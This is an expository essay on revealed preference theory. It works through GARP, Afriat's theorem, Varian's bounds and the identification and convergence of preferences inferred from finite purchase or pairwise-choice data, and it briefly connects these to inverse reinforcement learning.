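# Whether finitely many choices can reveal an agent's preferences, and what follows for inferring human values from behaviour

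## Choices, preferences and what it means to recover one from the other

Revealed preference theory is the branch of economics that infers how people rank options from what they choose. Paul Samuelson started it in 1938 with a condition that a consumer's purchases must meet if she always buys the goods she likes best among those she can afford. Since then, economists have mostly either tested whether recorded purchases meet such conditions or studied what an observer could learn from an unlimited record. Because real records are finite, Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022) ask in *Exact inference from finite market data* whether an observer who has seen only finitely many of a person's choices can work out how she would decide between options she has never faced.

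Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 6,144 frequent customers of a retail chain in southern China. For each customer they had 24 monthly observations of the average prices of meat and vegetables and the kilograms of each that she bought. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, used a similar American record, with 26 observations on each of 494 households over two years. Suppose one of the Chinese shoppers never bought basket A (3 kg of meat and 4 kg of vegetables) or basket B (2 kg of meat and 7 kg of vegetables), and never had to choose between them. Do her 24 months of purchases show which one she would prefer?

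### Rankings, budgets and demand

The observer wants to recover a preference relation. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe it as a completed questionnaire in which the person says, for every pair of options, whether she prefers one, prefers the other, or finds them equally desirable. The answers must be complete, meaning that every pair has an answer, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The strict part of the relation contains the pairs in which she prefers one option to the other, and the indifference part contains the ties.

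People often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire of this kind online, with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages, and only 15% of about 1,300 respondents gave no intransitive answers. A quarter of respondents answered intransitively about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The basic theory assumes that an agent's answers are always transitive.

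A utility function gives each option a number, higher for better. Only the order of the numbers matters. If a is best, b and c tie, and d is worst, then 5, −1, −1 and −17 represent the ranking just as well as 3, 2, 2 and 1. Any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same preference relation, which is what economists mean when they call utility ordinal. Recovering a preference in this sense can therefore show that the shopper ranks A above B, but not by how much.

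With prices p₁ and p₂ and an amount w to spend, she can afford any basket (x₁, x₂) for which p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ ≤ w. These baskets make up her budget set. If meat costs 20 yuan a kilogram, vegetables cost 4 yuan a kilogram and she has 80 yuan, the set is a triangle with corners at the empty basket, 4 kg of meat alone and 20 kg of vegetables alone. Her demand function gives the basket she would buy from each possible budget set. The supermarket record contains 24 values of that function.

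A preference relation rationalises a set of choices if it ranks every chosen basket at least as high as everything else that was available at the time. This allows ties. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, adopt the same weak notion for choices between two options, because a person who has to pick one may have liked the other equally well.

### Why the observer has to assume something

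Because ties are allowed, total indifference rationalises every possible record. If the shopper finds all baskets equally good, then whatever she bought was at least as good as whatever she left on the shelf, in every month and at any prices. Chambers and colleagues make this point, as do Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2020) in *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data*.

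It even rationalises records that look perverse. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a consumer who spends all her money on whichever good costs more. Say she has 2 coins. When meat costs 1 and vegetables cost 2, she buys one unit of vegetables; when the prices swap, she buys one unit of meat. Each time she could have had the other basket for half the money. If she wanted more of both goods, she could have taken the rejected basket and spent the spare coin on a little extra of each, so the basket she chose must be strictly better than the one she rejected. The two purchases then imply opposite strict rankings, and no preference of that sort can account for both. Total indifference accounts for them without difficulty. (A consumer who takes a high price as a sign of quality might also shop this way, and for good reason. The standard model leaves her out by assuming that prices affect what she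 can afford and nothing else.)

As long as total indifference is among the candidate preferences, no record of choices, however long, can establish that the shopper prefers A to B, because total indifference fits every record. The observer must therefore restrict the class of admissible preferences beforehand, and her inferences depend on that restriction. Excluding only total indifference is not enough. Chambers and colleagues show that preferences without any thick regions of indifference can fit every answer in a growing experiment and still approach total indifference as the experiment grows.

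### Monotone and convex preferences

Two restrictions recur throughout this literature, and both are easy to picture on a graph that shows baskets as points, with meat on the horizontal axis and vegetables on the vertical one. An indifference curve joins baskets that the shopper likes equally well.

A preference is monotone if more of every good is strictly better. Everything above and to the right of a point is then better than that point, everything below and to the left is worse, and indifference curves cannot slope upwards. Monotonicity therefore lets us use a choice to infer preferences over baskets that nobody has observed. Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021) explain in an earlier version of *Exact inference from finite market data* that a person who picks x over y must also prefer any basket with more of everything than x to any basket with less of everything than y.

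Suppose, for example, that in one month meat cost 20 yuan a kilogram and vegetables 4 yuan, and a shopper bought 2.9 kg of meat and 3.9 kg of vegetables for 73.60 yuan. She could instead have bought 2.1 kg of meat and 7.1 kg of vegetables for 70.40 yuan. Basket A contains slightly more of both goods than she bought, and basket B slightly less of both than that alternative. Every monotone preference that fits this one month's purchase ranks A above B. If she had bought something else, her choice might not have determined how she ranks the two baskets.

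A preference is convex if a mixture of two baskets is at least as good as the worse of them. The baskets at least as good as a given one then form a region without dents. If a shopper values any extra amount of either good, her indifference curves bow in towards the origin, which means that the more meat she already has, the fewer vegetables (or at least no more) she will give up for another kilogram of it. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) lists an equivalent condition, that every mixture of the baskets on a finite menu is at least as good as the worst basket on it. If the preference is strictly convex, a mixture of two different baskets is strictly better than the worse one, so each budget set has at most one best basket.

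Quah and Tang recall that, with ordinary budget sets, any finite record of purchases that fits some preference for more over less also fits one that is also convex. Such purchases therefore can never refute convexity on its own, but assuming convexity can still affect the observer's conclusions a good deal.

### Four claims about recovering a preference

Someone who says that choices reveal preferences may be making any of four claims, which differ in strength and in the data they require.

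The most modest sense of recovery is consistency, which means that at least one preference in the admissible class rationalises the record. For consumers with ordinary budgets, a theorem Sydney Afriat published in 1967 shows that consistency can be checked by searching the data for cycles. Both supermarket studies examined consistency. Echenique and colleagues found that 396 of their 494 households were inconsistent at some point, mostly by small amounts, typically around 6% of food spending. Chen and colleagues also had 1,055 of their shoppers make 22 investment decisions in an experiment, and found no correlation between how close a person came to consistency in the supermarket and in the experiment.

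Many different rankings can fit a record that passes the test. When there are many goods, passing is weak evidence that the person has a ranking at all, because someone who chose purchases at random would almost certainly pass too. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measured what share of all the ways of spending a series of budgets would pass. With ten observations, and prices about as dispersed as in American grocery data, the share is above 90% for nine goods and 99.96% for 24.

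Identification is a claim about unlimited data. It holds if only one preference in the class fits all the data an observer could ever collect, which for a consumer means her whole demand function. Consistent choices do not guarantee identification, as another of Osborne and Rubinstein's consumers shows. She spends all her money on the cheaper good. Whenever the two prices differ, three monotone rankings of baskets rationalise her purchases: by the total x₁ + x₂, by the larger of the two quantities, and by x₁² + x₂². But the first ranking places two units of each good above three units of one good alone (4 against 3), while the other two reverse that order (3 against 2, and 9 against 8). Purchases at equal prices might distinguish the first ranking from the other two, because an even split is then optimal only under the first. If she bought a single good at equal prices too, all three would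 still fit.

Only the first of these rankings is convex, so assuming convexity would identify it here, although the data alone cannot. Convexity is not always enough, however. Kübler and colleagues cite a 1977 example by Andreu Mas-Colell of two different preferences, both monotone and strictly convex, that produce the same demand at every price. Mas-Colell showed that demand does identify the preference under an added regularity condition, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how unevenly indifference curves can draw together.

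Convergence is the claim that if the observer keeps fitting an admissible preference to the choices as the record grows, any such series of preferences approaches the true one. Chambers and colleagues give a simple case where it fails. Someone choosing among the numbers from 0 to 1 prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, and an experimenter asks her about more and more of them but never about 0 itself. The experimenter could fit a utility function that equals 1 at the number 0, falls to zero before the smallest number asked about so far, and then climbs steadily back to 1. This function agrees with every answer. New questions about smaller numbers only move the drop closer to 0, and in the limit the fitted preference treats 0, the option she likes least, as tied with everything.

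The last claim, finite identification of a pair, is that after some finite number of observations, every admissible preference that fits the data ranks the two options the same way. With monotone preferences as the admissible class, the observation from the month in which the shopper bought 2.9 kg of meat settled the ranking of A and B. In their 2020 paper, Kübler and colleagues also require that a finite computation can confirm that the ranking is settled. Convergence alone does not provide such a test, because it may guarantee that wrong rankings of a given pair eventually disappear without letting the observer tell whether they already have.

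For consumers with sufficiently regular preferences, Kübler and colleagues prove that every strictly ranked pair is finitely identified, provided that the observed baskets eventually come arbitrarily close to every basket in the region of interest. For each such pair, some number of observations n is enough to reveal the ranking, but no single n is enough for all pairs. After 24 months of records, or 24 million, there will still be two baskets that the shopper ranks strictly but whose order the observer cannot determine. Approximate prediction is easier in this respect, since one sufficiently large n lets the observer forecast her purchases to within a chosen margin at all prices in a closed and bounded range of positive prices. Two years of shopping may not be enough to reveal how she ranks baskets A and B, but unless she is indifferent between them, a long enough continuation of a sufficiently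 varied record will be.

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the problem to agents that take a series of actions, such as drivers or robots. An observer watches the behaviour and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, whose total over time the behaviour maximises. The observer again has to find out from limited behaviour whether any such function fits, and then which one, in order to predict what the agent will do next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) takes both aims directly from the economics of consumer choice.

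## What a finite list of choices implies and what it leaves open

Three purchases can show how much an observer can infer from a finite record. Suppose a shopper buys only meat and vegetables. Each price below is the share of her monthly budget that a kilogram takes, so her income is always 1. (A and B now stand for new baskets.) In the first month both goods cost 1/8 and she buys A = (4, 4), four kilograms of each. In the second month meat costs 1/12 and vegetables 1/3.6, and she buys B = (6, 1.8). In the third month they cost 1/18 and 1/1.6, and she buys C = (9, 0.8).

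This shopper maximises x₁x₂, her kilograms of meat multiplied by her kilograms of vegetables, but the observer does not know this. Anyone with this utility function spends half her budget on each good at any prices, as she does here. Basket A gives her a utility of 16, B 10.8 and C 7.2. A fourth basket, D = (10, 1.2), would give her 12, but she never bought it. The observer wants to know how she ranks D against A, and can use only the cost of each basket in each month.

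| | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Cost of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month she bought A | 1 | 0.975 | 1.225 | 1.400 |
| Month she bought B | 1.444 | 1 | 0.972 | 1.167 |
| Month she bought C | 2.722 | 1.458 | 1 | 1.306 |

### Direct comparisons and chains

A basket x is directly revealed preferred to y if she chose x when she could afford y, and strictly so if y cost less than x. When she bought A, B would have cost 0.975, leaving 0.025 to buy a little more of both goods, so any monotone preference that fits her choice ranks A strictly above B. Likewise, B ranks strictly above C, which would have cost 0.972 when she bought B.

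The shopper never chose directly between A and C. In the month she bought A, C cost 1.225, which was more than she could afford. But her choices rank A above B and B above C, the shortest possible chain of revealed preference, so an observer can infer by transitivity that she ranks A above C.

D cost more than her budget in all three months, so no chain leads down to it, and she never bought it, so no chain starts from it. Monotonicity still places D above C, since D contains more of both goods, but it does not rank D against A, which has less meat and more vegetables than D.

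### Which cycles to rule out

Chains are useful only if they never contradict each other. Samuelson's weak axiom of 1938 rules out the shortest contradiction by requiring that a consumer who chose basket x when she could afford a different basket y never chooses y when she can afford x. The three purchases satisfy the axiom because she could not afford A when she bought B or C, and could not afford B when she bought C. Osborne and Rubinstein's consumer, who spends all her money on the more expensive good, violates it with two purchases.

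Samuelson's axiom is necessary for a preference with a single best basket in each budget set to explain the choices. Whether it was also sufficient remained open for some years. Peters and Wakker (1996) credit Ville (1946) and Houthakker (1950) with the answer, which is that one must exclude cycles of every length.

Choices can be consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole. A shopper has 2 coins to spend each month on tea, coffee or cocoa. In January tea costs 2, coffee 1 and cocoa 3, and she buys one unit of tea. In February tea costs 3, coffee 2 and cocoa 1, and she buys one unit of coffee. In March tea costs 1, coffee 3 and cocoa 2, and she buys one unit of cocoa. No two of these purchases contradict each other. When she chose tea she could have bought coffee, but when she chose coffee she could not afford tea, and the same holds for the other pairs. Yet together the purchases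 imply that she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) rules out such cycles by requiring that no chain of different baskets, each directly revealed preferred to the next, return to its starting point.

The meat and vegetable record could not have illustrated the problem because, as Rose proved in 1958, the weak axiom implies SARP when there are only two goods. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock work out exactly when this implication holds with more goods. Their condition compares the price lists of three months at a time, with each price expressed as a share of that month's budget. The two axioms are equivalent if, for every such trio, some weighted average of two of the lists is at least as high as the third for every good, or at most as high for every good. If any trio fails this condition, there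 are purchases that satisfy the weak axiom but violate SARP.

To see why the condition works, suppose a cycle runs from basket 1 to basket 2 to basket 3 and back to 1, and that prices in month 1 are no higher than an average of those in months 2 and 3. The shopper could afford basket 3 in both of those months, so she could also afford it at that average, and therefore in month 1. She chose basket 1 when she could afford basket 3, and basket 3 when she could afford basket 1, which violates the weak axiom. With two goods, every trio of price lists meets the condition, but the tea, coffee and cocoa prices do not. An observer with 24 months of prices and budgets can check all 2,024 trios without looking at any purchases. If the check fails, the observer has to look for longer cycles. *Essays on Revealed Preference* (Heufer, 2009) proves that these can be of any length when there are more than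 two goods.

SARP is too strict, however, for anyone who is sometimes indifferent. Suppose a shopper cares only about how many tins of beans she has, and two brands both cost 1 coin. With one coin to spend each day, she buys one brand on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Each tin is directly revealed preferred to the other, so she violates SARP and the weak axiom, although she did as well as she could on both days. The generalised axiom, GARP, forbids a cycle only if at least one of its links is strict, meaning that she passed over a basket cheaper than the one she chose. Her two tins cost the same, so her choices satisfy GARP. GARP is therefore the right test if "rationalise" allows ties, while SARP is right if the observer insists that every budget set has only one best basket.

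### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that a consumer who maximises a monotone preference satisfies GARP, because a cycle with a strict link would make some basket better than itself. Afriat proved the converse in 1967. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem, the following are equivalent for any finite record of purchases at positive prices:

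1. The record fits some preference that is locally non-satiated, which means that arbitrarily close to every basket there is a better one.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every observation t, that satisfy Afriat's inequalities, given below.
4. The record fits a utility function that is continuous, strictly increasing and concave.

Write xₜ for the basket she bought in month t, pₜ for that month's prices, and pₜ·x for the cost of basket x at those prices. Afriat's inequalities are

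uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket she bought in month t, and λₜ is the extra utility one more unit of money would have brought her that month. Replacing xₛ on the right-hand side with an arbitrary basket x gives a plane over the space of baskets, which has height uₜ at xₜ and rises in proportion to a basket's cost at month t's prices. The inequalities require every such plane to pass through or above the utility of every basket she bought. A concave function has this property because its graph never rises above its tangent planes.

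The utility function takes the height of the lowest plane at each point:

U(x) = the minimum over t of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ).

This lower envelope looks like a roof made of flat panels, and it fits her choices. If she could afford y in month t, then y cost no more than xₜ, so month t's plane has a height of at most uₜ at y. The envelope is never above that plane, so U(y) ≤ uₜ. By the inequalities, no plane passes below uₜ at xₜ, so U(xₜ) = uₜ, and nothing she could afford has higher utility than what she bought.

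The harder part of the proof is to show that suitable numbers exist whenever GARP holds. Dziewulski and colleagues choose them one observation at a time, working down from the top of the revealed ranking. In the example, A is at the top and gets utility 1 and multiplier 1 (the starting level does not matter). A's plane then has height 0.975 at B, which is the most B's utility can be, so B gets 0.975. B's plane must also reach a height of at least 1 at A. Since A costs 0.444 more than B at B's prices, any multiplier above about 0.056 is steep enough, and B also gets 1. At C, A's plane has height 1.225 and B's has height 0.947, so C gets the lower value, 0.947, and a multiplier of 1 is again steep enough.

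The observer can always complete this procedure. At the prices the shopper faced when buying a lower-ranked basket, any higher-ranked basket costs more than the whole budget, because otherwise the lower one would be revealed preferred to it as well. The observer can therefore make the lower basket's plane steep enough to pass above the higher baskets' utilities. Baskets at the same level receive the same utility. The inequalities between them hold as long as neither was cheaper when the shopper bought the other, and only this step needs GARP.

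*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* gives two standard tests that automate these steps. One searches for cycles and takes on the order of N³ operations for N observations. The other solves a linear programme with 2N unknowns and N² constraints, so two years of monthly purchases give 48 unknowns. If the shopper violates GARP, as most of the American households did, the programme has no solution and the observer needs some account of her mistakes.

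The first statement implies the fourth, which is surprising because the fourth requires much more. Purchases of this kind can therefore never refute convexity.

### Opposite rankings that fit the same choices

With the numbers just found, the utility of a basket is the smallest of three amounts: its cost at A's prices, its cost at B's prices minus 0.025, and its cost at C's prices minus 0.053. For D these are 1.4, 1.142 and 1.253, so D's utility is 1.142, while A's is 1. The resulting preference is monotone and convex and explains every purchase, but it ranks D above A, although the shopper prefers A.

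Other solutions of the inequalities reverse the order. One gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 8 and 6 and uses the same numbers as multipliers. A basket's utility is then the smallest of 10 times its cost at A's prices, 8 times its cost at B's and 6 times its cost at C's. D now has a utility of 7.83, below A's 10.

| | A | B | C | D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility x₁x₂ | 16 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 12 | A, D, B, C |
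| All multipliers 1 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.947 | 1.142 | D, A, B, C |
| Multipliers 10, 8 and 6 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 7.83 | A, B, D, C |

The three purchases allow D to rank first, just below A or just below B, and rule out only a rank at or below C. Requiring preferences to be strictly convex would not narrow these possibilities. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a construction by Matzkin and Richter that bends each plane slightly, so that every budget set has only one best basket. The construction requires Afriat's inequalities to hold strictly. The solution with multipliers of 10, 8 and 6 already meets this requirement, and the other solution does too if B's utility is lowered to 0.97 and C's to 0.94. D's utility is then 1.137 and A's is 1, and a small enough bend does not change the order.

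An observer who computes one Afriat utility and treats it as the shopper's own can therefore get her preferences wrong, even when she makes no mistakes and the computation is exact. The monograph on inverse reinforcement learning recommends estimating a set of utilities instead, because any increasing transformation of a utility explains the choices equally well. D provides a stronger reason, because the functions in the table disagree about what she would choose and so are not increasing transformations of one another.

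### Varian's bounds

In 1982, Hal Varian developed a method for working out what a finite list of choices implies about preferences. In *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) describe his question as one of recoverability, meaning how much an observer can learn about preferences without committing to one particular utility function that fits. For each basket, Varian identifies the set of baskets revealed better than it and the set revealed worse. Admissible preferences differ on how the remaining baskets compare with it.

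Both sets are easy to draw for a basket the shopper bought, such as A. The revealed-worse set contains every basket that cost less than her budget when she bought A, B or C, since a chain leads from A to both B and C. On a graph, this is the area under three crossing budget lines, and D lies outside it. The revealed-better set contains every basket with more of both goods than A, than a purchased basket with a chain down to A, or than a mixture of these. No chain leads down to A in this record, so the set contains only baskets with more than four kilograms of each good. D has only 1.2 kg of vegetables, so it is in the gap between the two sets.

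The gap is large enough to include a basket with 100 kg of meat and 3.9 kg of vegetables, which this shopper would value at 390, against 16 for A. Another shopper could make the same three purchases and yet prefer A to that basket. Suppose that in a fourth month meat cost 0.0002 and vegetables 0.2498, and she bought A again. She could have bought the basket with 100 kg of meat for 0.994, so her choice would rank A strictly above it. No chain of revealed preferences leads from B or C to A, so the four purchases satisfy GARP, and by Afriat's theorem some monotone and convex preference explains them all.

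Assuming convexity enlarges the revealed-better set. A, B and C are all at least as good as C, so under convexity any mixture of them is too. The basket (7.5, 1.3), halfway between B and C, must therefore be at least as good as C. Monotonicity alone would not show this, because the basket has less meat than C and less of at least one good than each of A and B. Nishimura and colleagues identify every pair of options that an observer can still rank without convexity, if she assumes only that utility is continuous and strictly increasing.

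Varian's method for a basket that the shopper never bought is to suppose that she had bought it. The observer finds all the prices at which this purchase could be added to the record without violating GARP. If buying D would reveal it preferred to A at all of these prices, then D is revealed better. *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* (Reny, 2014) proves that at least one such price list always exists for a finite record that satisfies GARP and a basket with some of every good. For D every price list is acceptable, because no chain leads down to D and so buying it cannot complete a cycle. If meat cost 0.09 and vegetables 1/12, D would use up her budget exactly and A would cost only 0.693, so buying D would rank it above A. If meat cost 1/20 and vegetables 1/2.4, prices at which this shopper really would buy D, A would cost 1.867, which is more than her budget, so buying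 D would not show which of the two she prefers. Since the answer depends on the prices, D is not revealed better than A. Only more observations, with budgets that link the two baskets by a chain, can show which is better.

These bounds assume that a single preference lies behind all the choices. The tea, coffee and cocoa buyer satisfies the weak axiom, but no monotone preference explains her choices. *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) shows that Varian's method may not be informative enough about such consumers. It explains their choices with a separate "local" utility function for each pair of observations, and derives new bounds from these functions.

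### Other budgets and infinite records

Afriat's theorem covers fixed prices per unit and finitely many purchases, and later work has relaxed both conditions. Forges and Minelli (2009) allow prices that vary with quantity. They replace the cost pₜ·x in Afriat's inequalities with a general cost function, which need only be continuous and strictly increasing. GARP is still necessary and sufficient for the purchases to fit a continuous, strictly increasing utility, but that utility is now built from curved surfaces instead of flat panels. If the cost functions are concave, as they are when each extra kilogram costs less than the last, the utility is still concave. Under other price schedules, GARP does not guarantee a concave utility, and purchases can show that none fits.

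Nishimura and colleagues go further and don't require the options to be baskets of goods. They replace the assumption that more of every good is better with a partial ranking of the options on which everyone agrees. For lotteries over sums of money, this ranking could place one lottery above another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount, and a higher chance for some. An adapted form of GARP then tests whether some preference that respects the partial ranking fits the choices.

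Goods sold only in whole units cause a different problem. Suppose someone has 3 coins on each of two occasions. One good costs 3 and the other 2, then the prices swap, and each time she buys one unit of the more expensive good. Her choices violate GARP, yet both maximise the total number of units, x₁ + x₂, which is a strictly increasing utility function. Buying the cheaper good would have left her a spare coin. The argument for a strict ranking depends on that coin buying a little more of both goods, but here it buys nothing. Dziewulski and colleagues report Polisson and Quah's result that maximising behaviour satisfies GARP again if she can spend leftover money on a divisible good, even one the observer never sees.

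Reny shows that for infinite records, such as a complete demand function, GARP is still necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility that represents a convex preference, but continuity and concavity are no longer guaranteed. In one of his examples, which Dziewulski and colleagues adapt, a shopper buys (1, 0) when both goods cost 1, so (0, 1) can be no better. At prices 1 and 2 and rising incomes, she then buys (1.5, 0), (1, 1/3), (0.75, 0.5) and so on, a sequence that approaches (0, 1). Each basket is strictly better than the one before, and all are better than (1, 0). Any utility that fits the whole record must therefore rise along the sequence and drop at its limit, so it cannot be continuous, even though every finite part of the record fits some continuous utility.

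A finite list of purchases is enough to show any violation of GARP, because each violation is a cycle with finitely many links. So if a demand function does not come from maximising any increasing utility function, some finite list of purchases proves it.

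## Learning a preference from choices between two options

Three months of purchases did not show whether the shopper prefers A, four kilograms each of meat and vegetables, to D, ten kilograms of meat and 1.2 of vegetables. An experimenter could offer the shopper two baskets at a time, let her keep one, and record which, without waiting for prices that link A and D. Each choice ranks only two baskets, whereas a purchase ranks one basket against a whole budget set. But the experimenter decides which options to compare, and they need not have prices, so they could be lotteries or incomes spread over several years.

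Choices between two options can also distinguish preferences that purchases cannot. Mas-Colell's example, which Chambers, Echenique and Lambert credit to Lloyd Shapley in *Preference Identification* (2018), has two preferences that produce the same demand. At the baskets she buys, the consumer would trade one good for another at the same rate under either preference, so her purchases would be the same. But the two preferences rank some pairs of baskets differently, so her choice from such a pair would show which of the two she has.

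### How one answer settles other pairs

The experimenter could ask about A and D directly, but there are infinitely many pairs and she can ask about only finitely many, so she has to infer the ranking of some pairs from answers about others. Suppose she offers (3.8, 3.8) and (10.5, 1.3). The shopper, who maximises x₁x₂, values these at 14.44 and 13.65 and takes the first. A contains more of both goods than the first basket, and D contains less of both than the second, so under monotonicity this one choice implies that the shopper prefers A to D.

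Kübler and colleagues prove that a question like this always turns up eventually. They assume that the preference is monotone, and continuous in the sense that a strict ranking survives small enough changes to both options. They also assume that the pairs on offer eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible pair. If the shopper strictly prefers basket x to basket y, and both contain some of every good, then by continuity she would still prefer x after the experimenter took a little of every good out of it and added a little of every good to y. The experimenter eventually offers a pair within those margins, where x̄ has slightly less of every good than x and ȳ has slightly more of every good than y. The shopper takes x̄. Any monotone preference that fits her choice ranks x above x̄, x̄ at least as high as ȳ, and ȳ above y, so it ranks x strictly above y.

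The proof needs only one answer in which the shopper chose a basket below x and rejected one above y, and the experimenter can check her list for it. How long she waits for that answer depends on how close x and y are in value to the shopper. For example, the shopper values A at 16 and the basket (10, 1.59) at 15.9. If the chosen basket is A with equal amounts of meat and vegetables removed, it must still be worth more than 15.9 to her, so less than 13 grams of each can be removed, and questions this close to a given pair are rare.

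If she is indifferent between x and y, the experimenter will wait forever for a choice that ranks one above the other. Any basket larger than y is then better than any basket smaller than x, so she never chooses the smaller basket in a way that would show she prefers x to y. The same holds with x and y swapped. While waiting, the experimenter cannot tell whether she is indifferent or has a preference too slight to have shown up yet.

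### From one pair to almost all pairs

Suppose the experimenter has asked the shopper to choose between every pair of baskets on a grid, where quantities are multiples of 100 grams up to some maximum. To rank two new baskets, she rounds the quantities in one down to the grid and those in the other up. If the shopper chose the rounded-down basket over the rounded-up one, the shopper also prefers the first new basket to the second. If the test fails whichever basket she rounds down, the two are nearly tied. A finer grid can rank pairs that are closer to tied, but no grid can rank every pair.

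Kübler and colleagues generalise the argument using compactness, a property of closed and bounded sets. If a collection of open regions covers such a set, finitely many of those regions cover it. Each pair (x, y) can be treated as a single point, which for two goods has four coordinates. Once the experimenter knows that x̄ ranks above ȳ, she also knows that every x larger than x̄ ranks above every y smaller than ȳ, and these pairs form an open block. By continuity, such blocks together cover all the strictly ranked pairs.

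There are infinitely many blocks, and finitely many answers cannot settle them all. So the experimenter sets aside the near ties and the pairs near the edges of the region she cares about, so that the remaining strictly ranked pairs form a closed and bounded set. Finitely many blocks cover that set and finitely many answers settle each block, so the total number of answers is finite. Under a monotone preference, the baskets that tie with a given one form only a thin curve or surface, so exact ties take up no volume. The experimenter can therefore make the part she sets aside as small as she likes, but she cannot eliminate it. For two baskets drawn at random from a bounded region, the chance that her list already determines the shopper's choice approaches 1 as the list grows.

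Pairwise answers can also predict choices from larger menus. Kübler and colleagues show that, for a closed, bounded and convex menu, finitely many answers are enough to locate the shopper's favourite option to within any chosen margin. This result requires a stronger form of convexity of preferences: the shopper must prefer the favourite to every option more than a given distance away by enough that adding a little of every good to the distant option would not make up the difference.

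### Options with no agreed direction of improvement

So far, each answer has settled many others because everyone prefers more of every good. People don't share such a preference for all options. *Preference Identification* gives the example of places at different schools, where monotonicity would require every family to rank the schools in the same order. In their later paper, Chambers and colleagues replace monotonicity with weaker conditions that also cover lotteries over such places.

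They describe an experimenter, Alice, who offers pairs of options to a subject, Bob. He must pick exactly one from each pair, so he cannot report a tie. Alice asks one question at a time, and after each answer she fits a preference from a class she chose in advance. She wants to know whether her fitted preferences approach Bob's.

Her experiment must be exhaustive, meaning that the options she uses come arbitrarily close to every possible option and that she eventually asks about every pair of the options she uses. This is easy to arrange. If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, for example, she could list the fractions and work through every pair in turn.

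The preferences in her class must be continuous and locally strict. A preference is locally strict if, whenever it ranks x at least as high as y, there are options arbitrarily near x and y that it ranks strictly in the same direction. Total indifference fails this test, and so does any preference with a thick region of ties. Monotone preferences pass, because adding a little of every good to x makes it strictly better than y. Someone who ranks lotteries over school places by expected utility (the average of the schools' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) also has locally strict preferences, unless she finds all schools equally good. Shifting a little probability in x towards her favourite school, and in y towards her least favourite, breaks any tie.

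Local strictness guarantees that an exhaustive experiment can distinguish any two admissible preferences. Suppose Ann ranks x at least as high as y, while Ben ranks y strictly above x. Because Ben's preference is continuous, he also ranks options near y above options near x. Because Ann's is locally strict, she ranks some x′ near x strictly above some y′ near y. Ann and Ben therefore have opposite strict rankings of x′ and y′, and by continuity, of all pairs close enough to that one. Alice eventually asks about one of those pairs, and Ann and Ben would choose differently.

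### Perfect fits that approach the wrong preference

An unlimited record of answers therefore identifies Bob's preference. Without a further condition, however, even a long finite record may not come close to identifying it. Explaining why requires an exact definition of "approach".

A sequence of fitted preferences converges to a limit if two conditions hold. First, if the limit ranks x at least as high as y, then each fitted preference ranks the first option of some pair at least as high as the second, and these pairs converge to (x, y). Second, if infinitely many fitted preferences each rank the first option of some pair at least as high as the second, and these pairs converge to (x, y), then the limit also ranks x at least as high as y. If the limit is Bob's own preference and he strictly prefers x to y, the second condition rules out infinitely many fitted preferences ranking y at least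 as high as x, so from some point onwards they all rank x strictly higher. If Bob is indifferent between x and y, the fitted preferences may keep ranking either one strictly higher forever.

If the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, a preference can be drawn as the region of a square containing every point (x, y) where x is at least as good as y. A preference for larger numbers fills the triangle where x ≥ y, and total indifference fills the whole square. The distance between two preferences is the Hausdorff distance between their regions, which is the greatest distance from a point in either region to the nearest point in the other. For the triangle and the whole square it is about 0.71, because the corner (0, 1) is the point of the square furthest from the triangle and lies that far from it.

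Chambers and colleagues' example of failed convergence, with Bob preferring larger numbers and Alice never asking about 0, fits this picture. Her class contains every locally strict preference, and her fits come from these utility functions, one for each whole number k from 2 upwards:

uₖ(x) = 1 − kx if x ≤ 1/k, and uₖ(x) = (kx − 1)/(k − 1) if x > 1/k.

| Number x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
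|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₅(x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1 |
| u₁₀(x) | 1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 1 |

If Alice has asked only about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, u₅ fits all of Bob's answers. When she adds 0.1, Bob prefers 0.2 to 0.1. This contradicts u₅, but u₁₀ fits all his answers so far. Any finite experiment without 0 has a smallest number, and uₖ fits all the answers whenever 1/k is no larger than that number.

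These fits do not improve, because each uₖ gives 0 the same utility as 1. Its region therefore always contains the corner (0, 1) and stays about 0.71 from Bob's preference, as far as total indifference is. Each uₖ also ranks 0 at least as high as every other number, and every number at least as high as 1/k. Since 1/k approaches 0, 0 ties with every other number in the limit. A less careful choice of fits can be even worse. In *Preference Identification*, Alice's fits rank 0 strictly above 1 at every stage.

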